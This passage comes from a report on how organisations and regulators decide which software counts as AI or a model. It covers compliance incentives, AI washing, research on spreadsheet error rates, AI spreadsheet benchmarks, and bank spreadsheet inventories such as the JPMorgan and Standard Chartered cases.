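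Nobody knows the probability of a penalty, but it has been very low for employers that published nothing. The department chose the companies it reviewed from lists of employers that had already posted audits, and it told Columbia News Service in 2024 that it had received no complaints. If the probability were one in a thousand, even the $1.87 million penalty would have an expected cost of $1,870.

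Doubt about whether a tool is in scope lowers the expected penalty further. If an employer thinks there is a 30% chance that the city would find its tool covered, the expected penalty is 0.3 × p × F. For 250 days of use, the chance of detection would then have to reach about 18%, instead of 5.3%, to deter it. A vague test can therefore weaken the deterrent even for an employer that would never knowingly break a clear rule.

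The inequality omits other influences on an employer's decision to declare a tool. An audit may show that the tool selects one group much less often than another, so an employer that fears a discrimination lawsuit has another reason not to declare it. But an undeclared tool can also lead to bad publicity or a lawsuit, and many companies obey laws whose expected penalties are tiny. The employers that gave up their tools while the city was enforcing nothing may have overestimated the risk of a fine, feared something other than a fine, or not wanted to break the law. The inequality therefore shows the general direction of the incentive, but it is a poor predictor of what any given employer will do.

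In the EU, a provider that registers an exemption from the high-risk class is more likely to be inspected than one that decides its software isn't AI at all, because authorities may use the database of registrations to choose what to check.

The Omnibus strengthened enforcement for some systems, mainly those from companies that also developed the underlying general-purpose model and those inside very large online platforms. The EU's AI Office supervises these systems and can fine a company for breaking any provision that applies to them. If the company refuses an inspection or an order to supply information, the office can add a daily charge of up to 5% of the company's average daily turnover.

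### Creative compliance and regulatory arbitrage

Legal scholars described this sort of behaviour long before there were AI laws. In *The Elusive Spirit of the Law*, Doreen McBarnet and Christopher Whelan (1991) write about "creative compliance", in which a company keeps to the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose. For example, UK law required a parent company to include its subsidiaries' debts in the group's accounts, but until 1989 it defined a subsidiary mainly by whether the parent held more than half of the shares or controlled who sat on the board. Some companies borrowed through firms they controlled in other ways, which kept the debts out of the group's accounts. Parliament then extended the definition to firms over which the parent exercised a dominant influence.

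A broader standard like this is harder to design around, but McBarnet and Whelan doubted that it would stay broad. Companies ask what the standard means in practice, and regulators' answers become new rules with boundaries that companies can design around. Something similar happened in New York when the department defined "substantially assist" partly by how much weight a tool's output gets compared with other criteria.

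Victor Fleischer's *Regulatory Arbitrage* (2010) examines deals that exploit a gap between the economic substance of a transaction and its legal treatment. Fleischer argues that practical obstacles limit such deals. Restructuring a company takes time and legal fees, and may make the business work less well. Rewriting a software description takes almost no time or money, so relabelling should be more common than redesign where a scope test relies on the owner's description.

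That is an inference from tax and corporate law, and there is less direct evidence about AI. When New York employers said the law didn't apply to them, and when US agencies removed flags under the "principal basis" wording, no outsider examined the software to see whether they were right.

### Firms that overstate their AI

Some firms do the opposite, a practice critics call AI washing. They claim to use AI when they use little or none, because the label attracts customers and investors.

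In March 2024, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) settled cases against two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, which paid $400,000 between them. Delphia had told the public that it used machine learning on its clients' data to guide investments, but the SEC found that it could not do this. In April 2025, US prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app that had raised more than $42 million. They alleged that overseas workers were manually completing purchases that investors thought the app's AI was making.

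For *The State of AI* (2019), the investment firm MMC Ventures reviewed 2,830 European companies classed as AI start-ups and found no evidence that AI was important to the product in about 40% of them. In many cases outside databases had applied the label, so the start-ups had not necessarily lied. But they had little reason to object, since MMC reported that AI start-ups attracted 15% to 50% more funding than other software companies.

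A firm gains financially by overstating its AI if the benefit is larger than the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught. A 15% premium on a $10 million funding round is worth $1.5 million, while Delphia's penalty was $225,000, so the claim would be profitable even if the SEC were certain to discover it. However, part of the premium may be due to the quality of the companies rather than the claim, and the calculation leaves out the possible prison sentence that the founder of Nate faces.

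A vendor might call the same résumé ranker "AI-powered" in a brochure and "a tool for organising applications" in its compliance file. Because the Commission's draft guidelines count promotional material as evidence of a system's purpose, an authority could use the brochure to challenge the file. But the brochure may be wrong, and the authority would have to examine the software to find out. A public agency that relies on such brochures to fill in its AI inventory will probably list some ordinary software as AI.

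## How often spreadsheets are wrong

The spreadsheet is the standard example of software considered too simple to need oversight. The European Commission, New York City and US bank supervisors all leave at least some spreadsheets out of scope. Whether these exclusions are safe depends partly on how often spreadsheets are wrong, which researchers have been measuring since the 1980s.

### Errors in the laboratory

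In a typical experiment, people read a description of a business problem and build a spreadsheet to solve it. The researcher knows the right answer and can therefore find every error. The usual measure is the cell error rate, the share of cells that contain an error. A cell that is wrong only because it uses a figure from another wrong cell does not count.

Raymond Panko of the University of Hawaii has collected studies of spreadsheet errors for decades. In *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (2016), he reports an average cell error rate of 3.9% across 14 laboratory studies, in which 967 people worked alone on various tasks. Programmers make errors at a similar rate before testing. In four large collections of software inspections, 1.9% to 3.7% of lines had an error.

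People make fewer spreadsheet errors on easy tasks, but they still make some. *Spreadsheet Errors* (Panko, 2000) lists results for a deliberately simple problem about building walls that required no accounting knowledge. Undergraduates got 2.2% of cells wrong, and 35% of their spreadsheets contained at least one error. For MBA students with a lot of spreadsheet experience, the figures were 1.1% and 24%, but there were only 17 of them and the difference was not statistically significant. Working in groups seems to help more than experience does. In another experiment, people working alone got 4.6% of cells wrong, while groups of three got 1.0% wrong.

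### From one cell to the final figure

A rate of 3.9% sounds tolerable, but a final figure may depend on a long chain of cells, and one wrong cell is usually enough to spoil it. If each cell has a probability e of being wrong, it has a probability 1 − e of being right. The probability that all n cells in the chain are right is (1 − e) multiplied by itself n times, so:

chance of a wrong final figure = 1 − (1 − e)^n

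With an error rate of 1% and 100 cells, 0.99^100 is about 0.37, which leaves a 63% chance of a wrong result.

| Cell error rate | 5 cells | 25 cells | 100 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% | 10% |
| 1% | 5% | 22% | 63% |
| 3.9% | 18% | 63% | 98% |

The top row is close to what software companies achieve after devoting a third or more of their effort to testing. Most people find the bottom row hard to believe. *Thinking is Bad* (Panko, 2008) reports that many people who hear that 5% of formulas are wrong put the chance of an error in the whole spreadsheet at 15% or 20%, when it is already 40% with only ten formulas.

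The calculation assumes that errors are independent, so that a mistake in one cell does not make a mistake in another more likely. In practice, errors cluster. Someone who misunderstands depreciation, for example, will get every depreciation formula wrong. For the same average error rate, clustering concentrates errors in fewer spreadsheets, so more spreadsheets are free of errors than the calculation predicts. The calculation also assumes that every cell affects the final figure and that no two errors cancel out.

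Copying makes n, the number of independent formulas, much smaller than the total. *An auditing protocol for spreadsheet models* (Powell, Baker and Lawson, 2008) examined 50 spreadsheets with a median of 1,294 formulas. Most were copies of a formula in a neighbouring cell, and the median number of distinct formulas was only 105 or 193, depending on the program used to count them. At an error rate of 1% per formula, 1,294 independent formulas would make a wrong result practically certain. The chance is 65% with 105 formulas and 86% with 193. Panko therefore counts only the original formulas, though people also make mistakes when they copy.

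The welfare office's workbook might have five original formulas: one for each of the three warning signs, one for the total and one that compares the total with seven. At an error rate of 3.9% per cell, the chance that at least one is wrong is 18%. But the analyst copies those formulas into a row for each applicant, so a single mistake could affect the score of everyone who applies.

### Where the 94% comes from

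Panko's other well-known figure concerns spreadsheets from real organisations. Inspectors examined 85 of them, usually for several days each, and found errors in 94%.

Three firms that check spreadsheets for clients supplied 75 of these 85: Coopers & Lybrand 23, KPMG 22 and Mercer 30. Clients presumably pay for these checks when a model is large and a lot of money depends on it. Seven more came from the UK tax authority, whose auditors could stop early if a spreadsheet seemed unlikely to contain a significant error. None of the 85 were drawn at random, so the 94% describes spreadsheets that somebody had a reason to inspect. The rate for all the workbooks in an ordinary office could be quite different.

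However, the inspectors counted only significant errors. Coopers & Lybrand reported spreadsheets whose results were off by at least 5%, KPMG reported "major errors", and the tax authority reported only errors that led to a demand for more tax. In 1992, the tax authority had applied the same standard to 273 small-business spreadsheets and found such errors in only 11%. Panko attributes the low figures in older audits to weaker methods, but small firms' tax spreadsheets may also have been better, or easier to get right.

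The Mercer group is the weakest part of the evidence. Powell, Baker and Lawson (2008), in *A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet errors*, point out that Mercer's auditors examined first drafts, which the developers went on to revise six times on average. The auditors also counted "issues" to discuss with the developer, which may or may not have been errors. Leaving out Mercer's 30 spreadsheets barely changes the share with errors, which is 91% (50 of 55) for the rest. But it lowers the average cell error rate a lot. Panko had earlier calculated 5.2% from 43 real spreadsheets, including Mercer's 30, and the other 13 average about 1.3%.

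### Finding the errors

Checking a spreadsheet catches fewer errors than most people expect. Researchers usually measure this by planting errors and asking people to find them. In nine such experiments with more than 1,000 participants, people found 60% of the errors on average.

The average hides large differences between kinds of error. In one of the studies, by Warren Anderson, 65 people with an average of nearly seven years' experience looked for 15 planted errors and found 37% of them. They did best with a formula that left out a variable, which 58% noticed. Only 15% spotted a number stored as text, 6% a faulty lookup formula and 2% a date problem.

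Planted errors may be easier or harder to find than real ones. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (Aurigemma and Panko, 2010) avoided this problem by using 44 spreadsheets in which students had made 97 errors of their own. Other students found 56% of the errors. Two error-checking programs flagged almost none, although the study did not test the programs' maps of how formulas are laid out. Most of the errors were planning mistakes, such as choosing the wrong calculation, which a program cannot easily detect when the formula is typed correctly.

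Adding two more inspectors helps less than one might hope. In an experiment by Panko, individuals found 63% of errors and teams of three found 83%. If each inspector had an independent 63% chance of catching any given error, three would miss only 0.37³, or about 5%. The teams missed 17%, presumably because some errors are hard for everyone to find.

People who build spreadsheets are also poor judges of whether they contain errors. Panko and a colleague asked students who had just finished a spreadsheet how likely they were to have made a mistake. The median answer was 10%, but 86% of the students had made one. Well over half of them, when told this result in class, raised their hands to say they were probably among the 14% who had made no error. Professionals might be better calibrated, but the finding raises doubts about any regime in which a tool's owner decides whether it is risky enough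 to need checking.

### Do the errors matter?

Powell and colleagues at Dartmouth College accept that errors are common but argue that nobody can put a reliable number on them. Researchers define errors differently, and many do not explain their definition or how they searched. Some count a number typed directly into a formula as an error, while others call it bad practice because the result is still correct. Laboratory results also may not apply to real work, because a student builds a small spreadsheet in one sitting and never uses it, while an office may use and correct the same workbook for years.

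They therefore ran two audits of their own. In the first, business and engineering students and recent graduates examined the 50 spreadsheets using two checking programs, without access to the people who built them. They found errors in 47 of the 50, affecting 1.79% of 270,722 formulas. More than a third of the separate errors were numbers typed into formulas, and under a stricter definition of an error, the share of formulas affected falls to about 0.8%.

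The second audit, *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets* (Powell, Lawson and Baker, 2008), measured how errors affected results. The researchers asked 25 volunteers in five organisations for one spreadsheet each. Two researchers examined each one separately, discussed every suspicious cell with the spreadsheet's developer, corrected the confirmed errors and recorded how much the most important affected figure changed.

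The researchers raised 381 issues, of which 117 turned out to be errors. Forty-seven of the errors had no effect, often because a formula pointed to the wrong cell but that cell happened to contain the right number. Most of the others changed a figure by less than 10%, but four changed a figure by more than 100%. The largest dollar error was more than $100 million.

*In Pursuit of Spreadsheet Excellence* (Croll, 2008) lists the same results workbook by workbook. Sixteen of the 25 contained an error, and 11 contained one that changed a result. None of the five from one small consulting firm contained an error. Croll calculates that this was very unlikely to be luck and infers that the firm had an unusually careful process for building or testing spreadsheets.

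Panko responds that the Dartmouth auditors worked too fast. They spent an average of 3.25 hours on each of the 50 spreadsheets, compared with about a person-week in the slower inspections that found cell error rates of 1.2% to 2.5%. Software inspectors start to miss more errors when they read more than about 100 lines an hour. But a spreadsheet with 193 distinct formulas takes only about two hours at that speed, which weakens the objection. A better objection seems to be that the auditors could not ask what a spreadsheet was for, so they would have missed formulas that were neatly written but wrong for the purpose.

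The second audit addressed that objection and found errors in 64% of spreadsheets instead of 94%. But the volunteers had chosen which spreadsheet to submit, and they helped decide what counted as an error in their own work. Some told the researchers that a formula "wasn't quite right" but gave the right answer.

The two sides disagree less about how serious the errors are than their papers suggest. Panko (2008), in *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors*, accepts that quite a few errors are probably too small to matter and puts the share of spreadsheets with a "show stopper" at about 5%. That estimate seems to rest largely on professional auditors' impressions. If it is right, an organisation with 1,000 working spreadsheets has about 50 with an error bad enough to invalidate the result, and its staff don't know which ones.

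Both sides measure how serious an error is mainly by how much it changes a total or a business decision, which suits a budget better than a tool that scores people. If an error in the welfare workbook gives one applicant seven points instead of six, that applicant's rent support stops, but the number of flagged applicants rises only from 800 to 801, a change of about 0.1% by the Dartmouth measure.

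### Spreadsheets that AI writes or checks

Staff increasingly ask AI to write formulas or build whole workbooks, and its results in tests from 2025 and 2026 are mixed.

AI can already check for errors better than a person can on a small task. Thorne (2025), in *Large Language Models for Spreadsheets*, gave 20 models a simple spreadsheet with 12 planted errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro found all 12, while the weakest models, including Microsoft's Copilot, found four.

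Large workbooks are much harder. *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026) has 100 debugging tasks, averaging 21 sheets each, with no hint about where the errors are. The best model tested, Claude Opus 4.6, fully repaired 12% of them. When asked to complete partly built financial models, it got about 90% of the required cells right, but only 34% of the workbooks were right in every cell.

Those two figures show that the independence assumption can be badly wrong. The financial models required changes to an average of 1,165 cells. If each cell had an independent 10% chance of being wrong, practically no workbook would have been entirely correct, yet a third were. The errors must have been concentrated in the other two-thirds, where one bad formula can make hundreds of dependent cells wrong. Because the 10% counts every affected cell, it is not comparable with Panko's 3.9%, which counts each mistake once.

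*FormulaSPIN* (2026) provides a closer comparison. It describes a model trained to turn written requests into single formulas. About 10% of the formulas in a sample of 900 were wrong. The error rate was 8% for formulas with one or two functions, 6% for those with three or four, and 16% for those with five or more. This was a specialised research model, so general-purpose systems may do better or worse.

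The leading results on SpreadsheetBench's leaderboard date from March 2026, and newer models are stronger. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 ranked first on Vals AI's *Excel Modeling Benchmark* (2026), scoring 77% on building financial models. But *MBABench-2.0* (2026), from the same month, also tests whether a workbook is easy to check and modify, and its best agent passed only 16% of tasks. Many of the numerical errors came from misreading the instructions. One agent, for instance, paid staff their full monthly salary twice a month. Human inspectors also find planning mistakes like these hard to catch.

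AI can also make spreadsheets harder to inspect. *MBABench* (2026) found that some agents tend to enter a number instead of the formula that produces it. Even if the number is right, nobody can trace how the agent reached it, and it will not update when the inputs change.

So far AI has mostly changed who makes the errors, and somebody still needs to look for them. It could make checking much less work, especially for small workbooks like the welfare office's. But it also lets people build large workbooks without ever reading the formulas, and these people may be no better than Panko's students at guessing whether the result is right.

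### Simple methods and low risk

A scope test that exempts simple arithmetic uses a tool's method to judge how much harm it can do. This is partly reasonable, since Powell and colleagues considered complexity a major source of errors, and a workbook with five formulas is more likely to be right than one with 500. But people made errors even in the deliberately easy problem about walls, and Panko thinks most errors probably occur in the easy parts of a spreadsheet, because short formulas far outnumber long ones.

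The method is an even poorer guide to what depends on the answer. One of the best spreadsheets in the second Dartmouth audit assigned doctors and nurses to shifts, where a mistake would at worst have caused an awkward rota. A large financial firm calculated billions of dollars in tax liabilities with spreadsheets that the researchers found hard to understand and prone to error. Powell and colleagues had the impression that quality and risk were unrelated across their sample, though they did not measure risk.

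A tool can still do harm when its arithmetic is correct. The welfare workbook would flag the same shift workers even if all five formulas worked as the analyst intended.

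## How banks listed and controlled their spreadsheets

Inspecting one spreadsheet properly can take days, and a large bank has far too many for that. It has to choose which ones to check, and before that it has to find out which ones it has. Banks and other large firms developed a fairly standard routine for this:

1. The firm defines end-user computing and decides which tools its policy covers.
2. It asks managers to declare the tools their departments use.
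3. It ranks the tools by how much damage an error could do.
4. It imposes controls on the important ones, such as keeping a dated copy of each version and having a second person review every change.
5. Owners confirm at intervals, often once a year, that the list is complete and the controls still work. This is called attestation.

The details vary from firm to firm, but the three schemes compared in *Governance of Spreadsheets through Spreadsheet Change Reviews* (2012) all include an inventory, controls and some training.

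*Controlling End User Computing Applications* (Chambers and Hamill, 2008) gives a frank account of the routine at an unnamed, mid-sized international bank that had grown quickly. The bank's external auditors remarked that it depended heavily on complex spreadsheets to produce its accounts. The bank replaced the spreadsheet that concerned the auditors most and started a project to deal with the rest.

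### Deciding what to list

The bank's policy covered databases, reporting programs and code as well as spreadsheets, but managers had to list only tools that were "business critical". A tool counted as business critical if it met any of six criteria, such as feeding a financial or regulatory report, supporting a large investment decision, or going to someone outside the bank.

This put the third step of the routine before the second. Managers had to rank a tool to know whether to declare it, so a tool wrongly ranked as unimportant never reached the list, where somebody else might have questioned the ranking. Managers ranked some tools too high and others too low, and many needed help to apply the criteria. Few felt they had a problem, and they tended to believe their own tools were unimportant or already under control.

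Other firms ranked spreadsheets by complexity. The accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers had suggested combining a spreadsheet's complexity with its type of use, so that a complex spreadsheet for financial reporting would rank as the riskiest. Chambers and Hamill decided against this because some of the bank's transactions exceeded €1 billion, so an error in even a simple spreadsheet could lose a great deal of money.

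A definition can also leave out whole departments. *A Practical Approach to Managing Spreadsheet Risk in a Global Business* (Lemon and Ferguson, 2010) describes a similar project at a global energy company. The project covered financial reporting tools throughout the group, but it covered tools for running the business only in the trading division. If marketing staff had used a faulty spreadsheet to set prices, it would have been outside the project's scope.

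### Getting managers to declare their tools

The bank's project team sent every manager a spreadsheet template asking for each critical tool's name and owner, how many people used it, how often it changed and whether anybody checked it. The team had to chase managers repeatedly for answers, and even then was not sure that it had heard about everything important.

The doubt was justified, because the team found several highly critical tools that nobody had listed because nobody thought they owned them. Staff used other tools so routinely that they no longer thought of them as separate tools. Chambers and Hamill did not think these omissions were necessarily sinister, and there was little reason to hide a tool that everyone in the department used every day. The bank's experience suggests that ordinary confusion about ownership is enough to cause the same gaps in an AI inventory, though a regulator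 who found them might suspect evasion.

Neither Chambers and Hamill nor Lemon and Ferguson count the tools that managers failed to declare, so the share of tools that each firm listed is unknown.

### Controlling what is on the list

The energy company's project identified about 900 critical tools, roughly 700 of them financial and 200 operational. Bringing each one up to standard took three to five days of work on average. The total was 2,700 to 4,500 days, or about 12 to 20 years for one person working 220 days a year. The project left out thousands of less important spreadsheets that the company knew about, although together they could have caused comparable damage.

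Some of the controls were weak even on the 900. The company required passwords, though it knew that Excel passwords were fairly easy to crack and mainly hoped to signal that the files were restricted. It also required owners to write down every change in a log. Lemon and Ferguson note that manual logs tend to break down over time, since there is no simple way to tell whether people are filling them in. For the most critical files, the company therefore bought software that recorded changes automatically and alerted a reviewer. (Both writers worked for Protiviti, the consultancy that ran the project, so they had some reason to present it as a success.)

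The bank could not apply the controls to some of its tools. One spreadsheet compared the trades in the bank's processing system with those in its general ledger. It loaded a report from each system and ran a 400-line macro, and then somebody had to make heavy corrections by hand. Locking the formulas would have achieved little because a person retyped part of the result every time. The only way to test the process would have been to reproduce the whole report separately, so the bank had to rebuild the tool before it could apply the controls.

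Managers also lacked the skills to apply the standards. More than 70 people came to the bank's sessions on good practice in Excel. All used the program regularly, but only five had taken a course in it, and none knew about its built-in function for auditing formulas.

### Keeping the list up to date

Lemon and Ferguson attribute much of the trouble with old inventories to the separation between the people who maintain the list and the people who use the tools. The energy company gave owners an online form to register new tools or update existing entries, and let line managers see which tools were listed for their area. Lemon and Ferguson say these changes, together with training and regular monitoring, improved the inventory "considerably", but they give no figures.

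*Defining and Adopting an End User Computing Policy* (2019) describes a financial firm that gave its inventory to the heads of department and asked them to keep it current. Its actuaries also used a macro to check that staff had completed the required control sheets in every spreadsheet in the valuation folder. This is an easy way to catch a missing signature, but it cannot show whether the person who signed understood the calculation, and it does not cover spreadsheets in other folders.

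Attestation has a more basic weakness, because owners can confirm only the tools they know about. A department head who forgot a spreadsheet in January will probably sign the list without it in December. Chambers and Hamill thought a manual inventory needed the threat of sanctions from internal audit to keep managers honest.

Modest losses at each step can add up to a large one. Suppose a hypothetical bank has 200 critical tools, and each step works for 80% of the tools that reach it. Managers declare 160 of the tools and rank 128 of those as critical. The controls work on about 102, and a year later they still work on about 82, or 41% of the bank's critical tools. The bank's directors would see a list of 128 critical tools and might reasonably assume it was complete.

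### What Sarbanes-Oxley added

Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act gave American companies a legal reason to list and control their spreadsheets, although it does not mention them. Panko and Ordway explain that the Act created a body to set standards for auditors, and that body's Auditing Standard No. 2 was at first the main guidance on how to check senior officers' assessment of their financial controls. If a figure in the accounts came from a spreadsheet, that spreadsheet was part of the reporting process, and officers who did not know about it could hardly vouch for it.

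*Controls over Spreadsheets for Financial Reporting in Practice* (2011) says companies should list the spreadsheets that fall within the Act's scope, decide how much control the "key" ones need, and plan how to add any missing controls. *Regulation and the Integrity of Spreadsheets in the Information Supply Chain* (2008) warned that a company with unmonitored spreadsheets in its critical reporting would fail the section 404 test. The furniture retailer Design Within Reach had a material weakness, a flaw serious enough to let a significant misstatement through, because it had not prevented unauthorised changes to the data and formulas in its spreadsheets.

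Under Section 404, someone outside the owner's department read the inventory, which mostly doesn't happen under New York's hiring law or with the Dutch algorithm register. An auditor who traces a number in the accounts back to its source will sometimes find a spreadsheet missing from the inventory. But this works only for tools that feed the accounts, so an auditor may never come across a spreadsheet used to decide who gets a loan. Chambers and Hamill found the policy templates written for Sarbanes-Oxley useful but too narrow for a bank that wanted to control all its critical tools.

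### A census of two servers

Instead of asking people what spreadsheets they have, an organisation can search their files. In *Spreadsheets in Financial Departments*, McDaid, MacRuairi and colleagues (2011) ran a scanning program over the shared finance folders of two organisations, neither of them a bank. One was a government body with about 400 employees, around ten of them in finance, and the other was a food wholesaler with 1,700 employees, up to 20 of them in finance.

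| | Government body | Food wholesaler |
|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheets found | 12,378 | 57,446 |
| Spreadsheets the program could analyse | 12,161 | 53,645 |
| Of those, share drawing data from other workbooks | 26% | 17% |
| Files with a password | 12 | 3,263 |

The program analysed 65,806 files, too many for managers to list from memory or for departments to control at three to five days each.

However, the number of files is a poor guide to the number of tools. Staff at both organisations did much of their routine work by copying the previous period's workbook and typing in new figures. A monthly report saved under a new name each time produces 120 files in ten years, but most people would call it one tool. Other staff added a sheet for each period, and one workbook had 356 sheets, each for a different week. An inventory needs a rule for what counts as one entry, and the same problem arises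 with AI when a dozen products use one vendor's model.

The most useful part of the census is probably the map of links between files. A workbook called "Day Bank Report" took data from nine others and supplied data to more than 250. A manager might easily leave it off a list of critical tools, but anyone who saw the map would want to look at it. Many other links were broken or pointed to files on an employee's own computer, and some pointed to temporary folders where someone had once opened an email attachment. When McDaid and colleagues showed managers the maps, the managers were concerned that some files were reading data from previous years. Some of these links may have been harmless leftovers, but the program could not distinguish them from the rest.

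### What scanning misses

The program searched only shared servers, so it missed any files that staff kept on their own machines. It also could not open 3,275 password-protected files, because the organisations did not supply the passwords. The energy company required passwords, among other controls, for its critical spreadsheets. In a firm with such a rule, a scanner without the passwords would be unable to open the files that staff had thought worth protecting.

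Scanning is also a poor way to judge a spreadsheet's importance. A scan can report a file's size, its age, who last saved it and how many formulas it has, but not how people use the results. The welfare office's fraud workbook would look like thousands of others, because it is small and uses ordinary functions to add up a few points, and about 70% of the wholesaler's files also contained a sum. Nothing in the workbook records that seven points stops somebody's rent support. Chambers and Hamill expected discovery tools to help with an inventory but not to replace asking managers, because the tools give only indirect evidence of how critical a spreadsheet is.

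A scan is at least easy to repeat, which matters because lists of files go out of date quickly. Staff at the wholesaler created between 600 and 1,000 spreadsheets a month. After a year without updates, a complete list of its 57,446 files would have been missing 7,200 to 12,000 new ones and covered 83% to 89% of the total, assuming nobody deleted any. Many of the new files would be routine copies of old ones, so a list of distinct tools would probably have gone out of date more slowly.

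The census came from a team that had helped develop the scanning software, and it covers two finance departments in one country. It also had no declared list to compare with the files. To find out how many of its critical tools were on its declared list, a bank would have to ask managers for those tools, scan the servers, and have someone check a random sample of the files that no manager had mentioned.

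### How the largest banks did on risk data

Bank supervisors have examined how well banks collect and report data about their risks for more than a decade. In 2013 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, published principles on the subject, known as BCBS 239. Under these principles, a bank should be able to quickly and accurately add up, for example, everything that one failing company owes to any part of the banking group. The principles allow banks to use spreadsheets for this if they have effective controls over them.

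The first group of global banks had to comply by January 2016. In the first assessment after that date, supervisors judged only one bank fully compliant, A-Team Insight reported. In the Committee's 2023 report, which has the most recent count, two of 31 banks complied fully, according to GARP (2026), an association of risk managers. No principle had been fully put into practice by every bank. Forvis Mazars' *Risk Data Aggregation Risk Reporting* (2024) adds that fewer banks were fully compliant in 2022 than in 2019.

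Full compliance is a strict test, since a bank that meets ten of the eleven principles still fails it. But the average rating also barely changed, rising by only 0.03 on a scale from 1 to 4 between 2019 and 2022, by PwC's calculation. Lambert's *Basel Data Aggregation and Reporting Needs Work* (2023) reported the Basel Committee's conclusion that all the banks had more to do "to attain or sustain full compliance". The Committee's January 2026 newsletter, *Implementation of the Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting*, describes continuing difficulties, but GARP found it "more qualitative than granular".

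These ratings show that some of the world's richest and most closely supervised companies could not reliably assemble information about their own business, even after years of notice. The ratings do not measure how many spreadsheets a bank has missed. A bank with an excellent spreadsheet inventory could still fail because two of its old systems record customers differently.

### JPMorgan's value-at-risk spreadsheets

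Two well-known bank failures involved spreadsheets, though in neither case had the bank simply overlooked the tool.

In 2012, JPMorgan Chase's London traders lost $6.2 billion on credit derivatives. The bank limited their risk partly through value at risk, an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose on all but the worst days. Staff ran the new model for this estimate through a series of spreadsheets, "copying and pasting data from one spreadsheet to another", according to the bank's internal report, quoted in Fortune's *Damn Excel* (2013).

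*How to Keep Your Spreadsheets Out of the Headlines* (Campbell, 2016) explains that one formula divided a change by the sum of two numbers when it should have divided by their average. If a rate rose from 4 to 6, the formula should have given 2 ÷ 5, or 40%, but it gave 2 ÷ 10, or 20%. Because the sum of two numbers is twice their average, the formula always halved the measure of volatility, and the value at risk came out too low.

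The bank knew about these spreadsheets and their importance, so listing them in an inventory would have added nothing. According to its internal report, its model reviewers had approved the new model in January 2012. They had noticed that staff operated it by hand and considered this error-prone, but they accepted a plan to automate the process. The bank failed in testing the formula before relying on it and in following up on the promise to automate.

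The $6.2 billion loss came from the traders' positions, not from the formula itself, and the bank's report put much of the blame on poor judgement and weak supervision. A correct figure would have given managers a stronger warning, but the traders had already exceeded their risk limits that January, and managers had responded by temporarily raising a limit while they waited for the new model. It is hard to say how much of the loss an accurate spreadsheet would have prevented.

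### Standard Chartered's liquidity reports

In December 2021, the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, fined Standard Chartered £46.55 million. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2021) gives a more complicated account than American Banker's headline, *StanChart hit with $61 million fine after spreadsheet error*, and presents the spreadsheet fairly favourably.

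In late 2017, the PRA was worried that the bank might run short of US dollars. It asked the bank to hold enough to last 91 days without most of its usual sources of funding, and to show every day that it did. A central reporting system produced the raw figures. Staff in India adjusted them by hand for transactions the system had not recorded and sent spreadsheets to a team in London. That team used another spreadsheet to calculate the dollar surplus, checked some cells against a second document, and submitted the return.

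In November 2018, treasury staff noticed that a cell in the London spreadsheet showed about +$10 billion, though it should never have been positive. The spreadsheet had accurately reproduced an error in the central system. The bank held its clients' collateral in four accounts at a clearing house. The system correctly left out three of them but included the fourth without the bank's obligation to return the money, which overstated the bank's dollar position by $7.9 billion.

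This was the fourth of five errors the bank found between March 2018 and May 2019, and the PRA did not trace any of them to a spreadsheet formula. Together, the fourth and fifth errors meant the bank had been below the 91-day level on about 40 of 413 days.

The bank had listed the return but ranked it too low. It tested the controls on "priority" liquidity reports every quarter and those on "non-priority" reports at a manager's discretion. It classed this return as non-priority and did not test its controls during the period. The ranking may once have been sensible, since staff generally expected the return to be abolished. But in late 2017 the PRA began to rely on it daily, and the bank did not carry out the annual review that might have raised its ranking. A file scan would not have detected the return's greater importance, because the document itself hardly changed.

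More testing might not have caught the errors, because the bank tested whether staff had performed the required checks, not whether the underlying data were right. Comparing cells in two documents from the same faulty system could not help much either. Staff found three of the five errors, including the two largest, by comparing the reported figures with a separate source or calculation. That control takes little effort and works even if nobody has classified the tool correctly.

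Part of the penalty was for the bank's delay in telling the PRA about the $7.9 billion error. Its staff met the PRA every fortnight to discuss liquidity but did not mention the error until four months after they first suspected it. The PRA called this failure particularly serious.

### Why staff build their own tools

The case for end-user computing is that official systems often cannot do work that has to be done. Chambers and Hamill found that the bank's core systems were sound but constantly behind its new products. Under the policy, managers had to either control a critical spreadsheet or move its work into a core system, but the long queue for IT development made the second option unrealistic for most tools. Heavy users of spreadsheets felt somewhat guilty about them but saw no alternative.

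Standard Chartered's fifth error supports them. The central system valued certain mortgage-backed securities too highly because nobody had configured it to apply a discount. The value had to be corrected by hand, but the team that made such adjustments did not know this one was needed. The bank had started a long-term programme to improve its systems in 2016, but staff were still correcting them manually three years later, so a ban on spreadsheets would have made the figures worse.

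The defence does not cover every tool. The project team at Chambers and Hamill's bank found staff putting considerable effort into reports because nobody had asked whether the core systems could produce them. The systems already could, with better quality control. The new policy therefore required a manager to consult the head of IT before approving a new critical tool. This could prevent duplicates, and it put the tool on the inventory from its first day, while its maker still remembered its purpose.

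The inventory also helped the IT department, because each spreadsheet on it did something that the official systems did not. Managers cooperated best when the team offered to make their spreadsheets quicker as well as safer, and were less keen on anything that looked like a restriction. The steering committee was uncomfortable with requiring a certificate from people who ran critical spreadsheets, even though it agreed that bus drivers should hold a special licence because of the risks they carry.

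By then the bank had its first inventory of critical tools and could report what proportion of them nobody checked. Finding the tools and reducing their risks was difficult, but Chambers and Hamill came to think the main problem was getting someone to maintain the list, run the training and pay for the software. Managers were responsible for their own spreadsheets, and the operational risk and IT departments each declined to take on these shared tasks. After a change of executives the project lost its support, and the bank suspended it.

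## What banks count as a model

Chambers and Hamill's bank could suspend its spreadsheet project when the project lost support. From 2011 to April 2026, American banks had less freedom with their models. Federal supervisors expected a bank to list all its models and have someone independent test each one. The definition of a model mattered a great deal because supervisors expected less for calculations that fell outside it.

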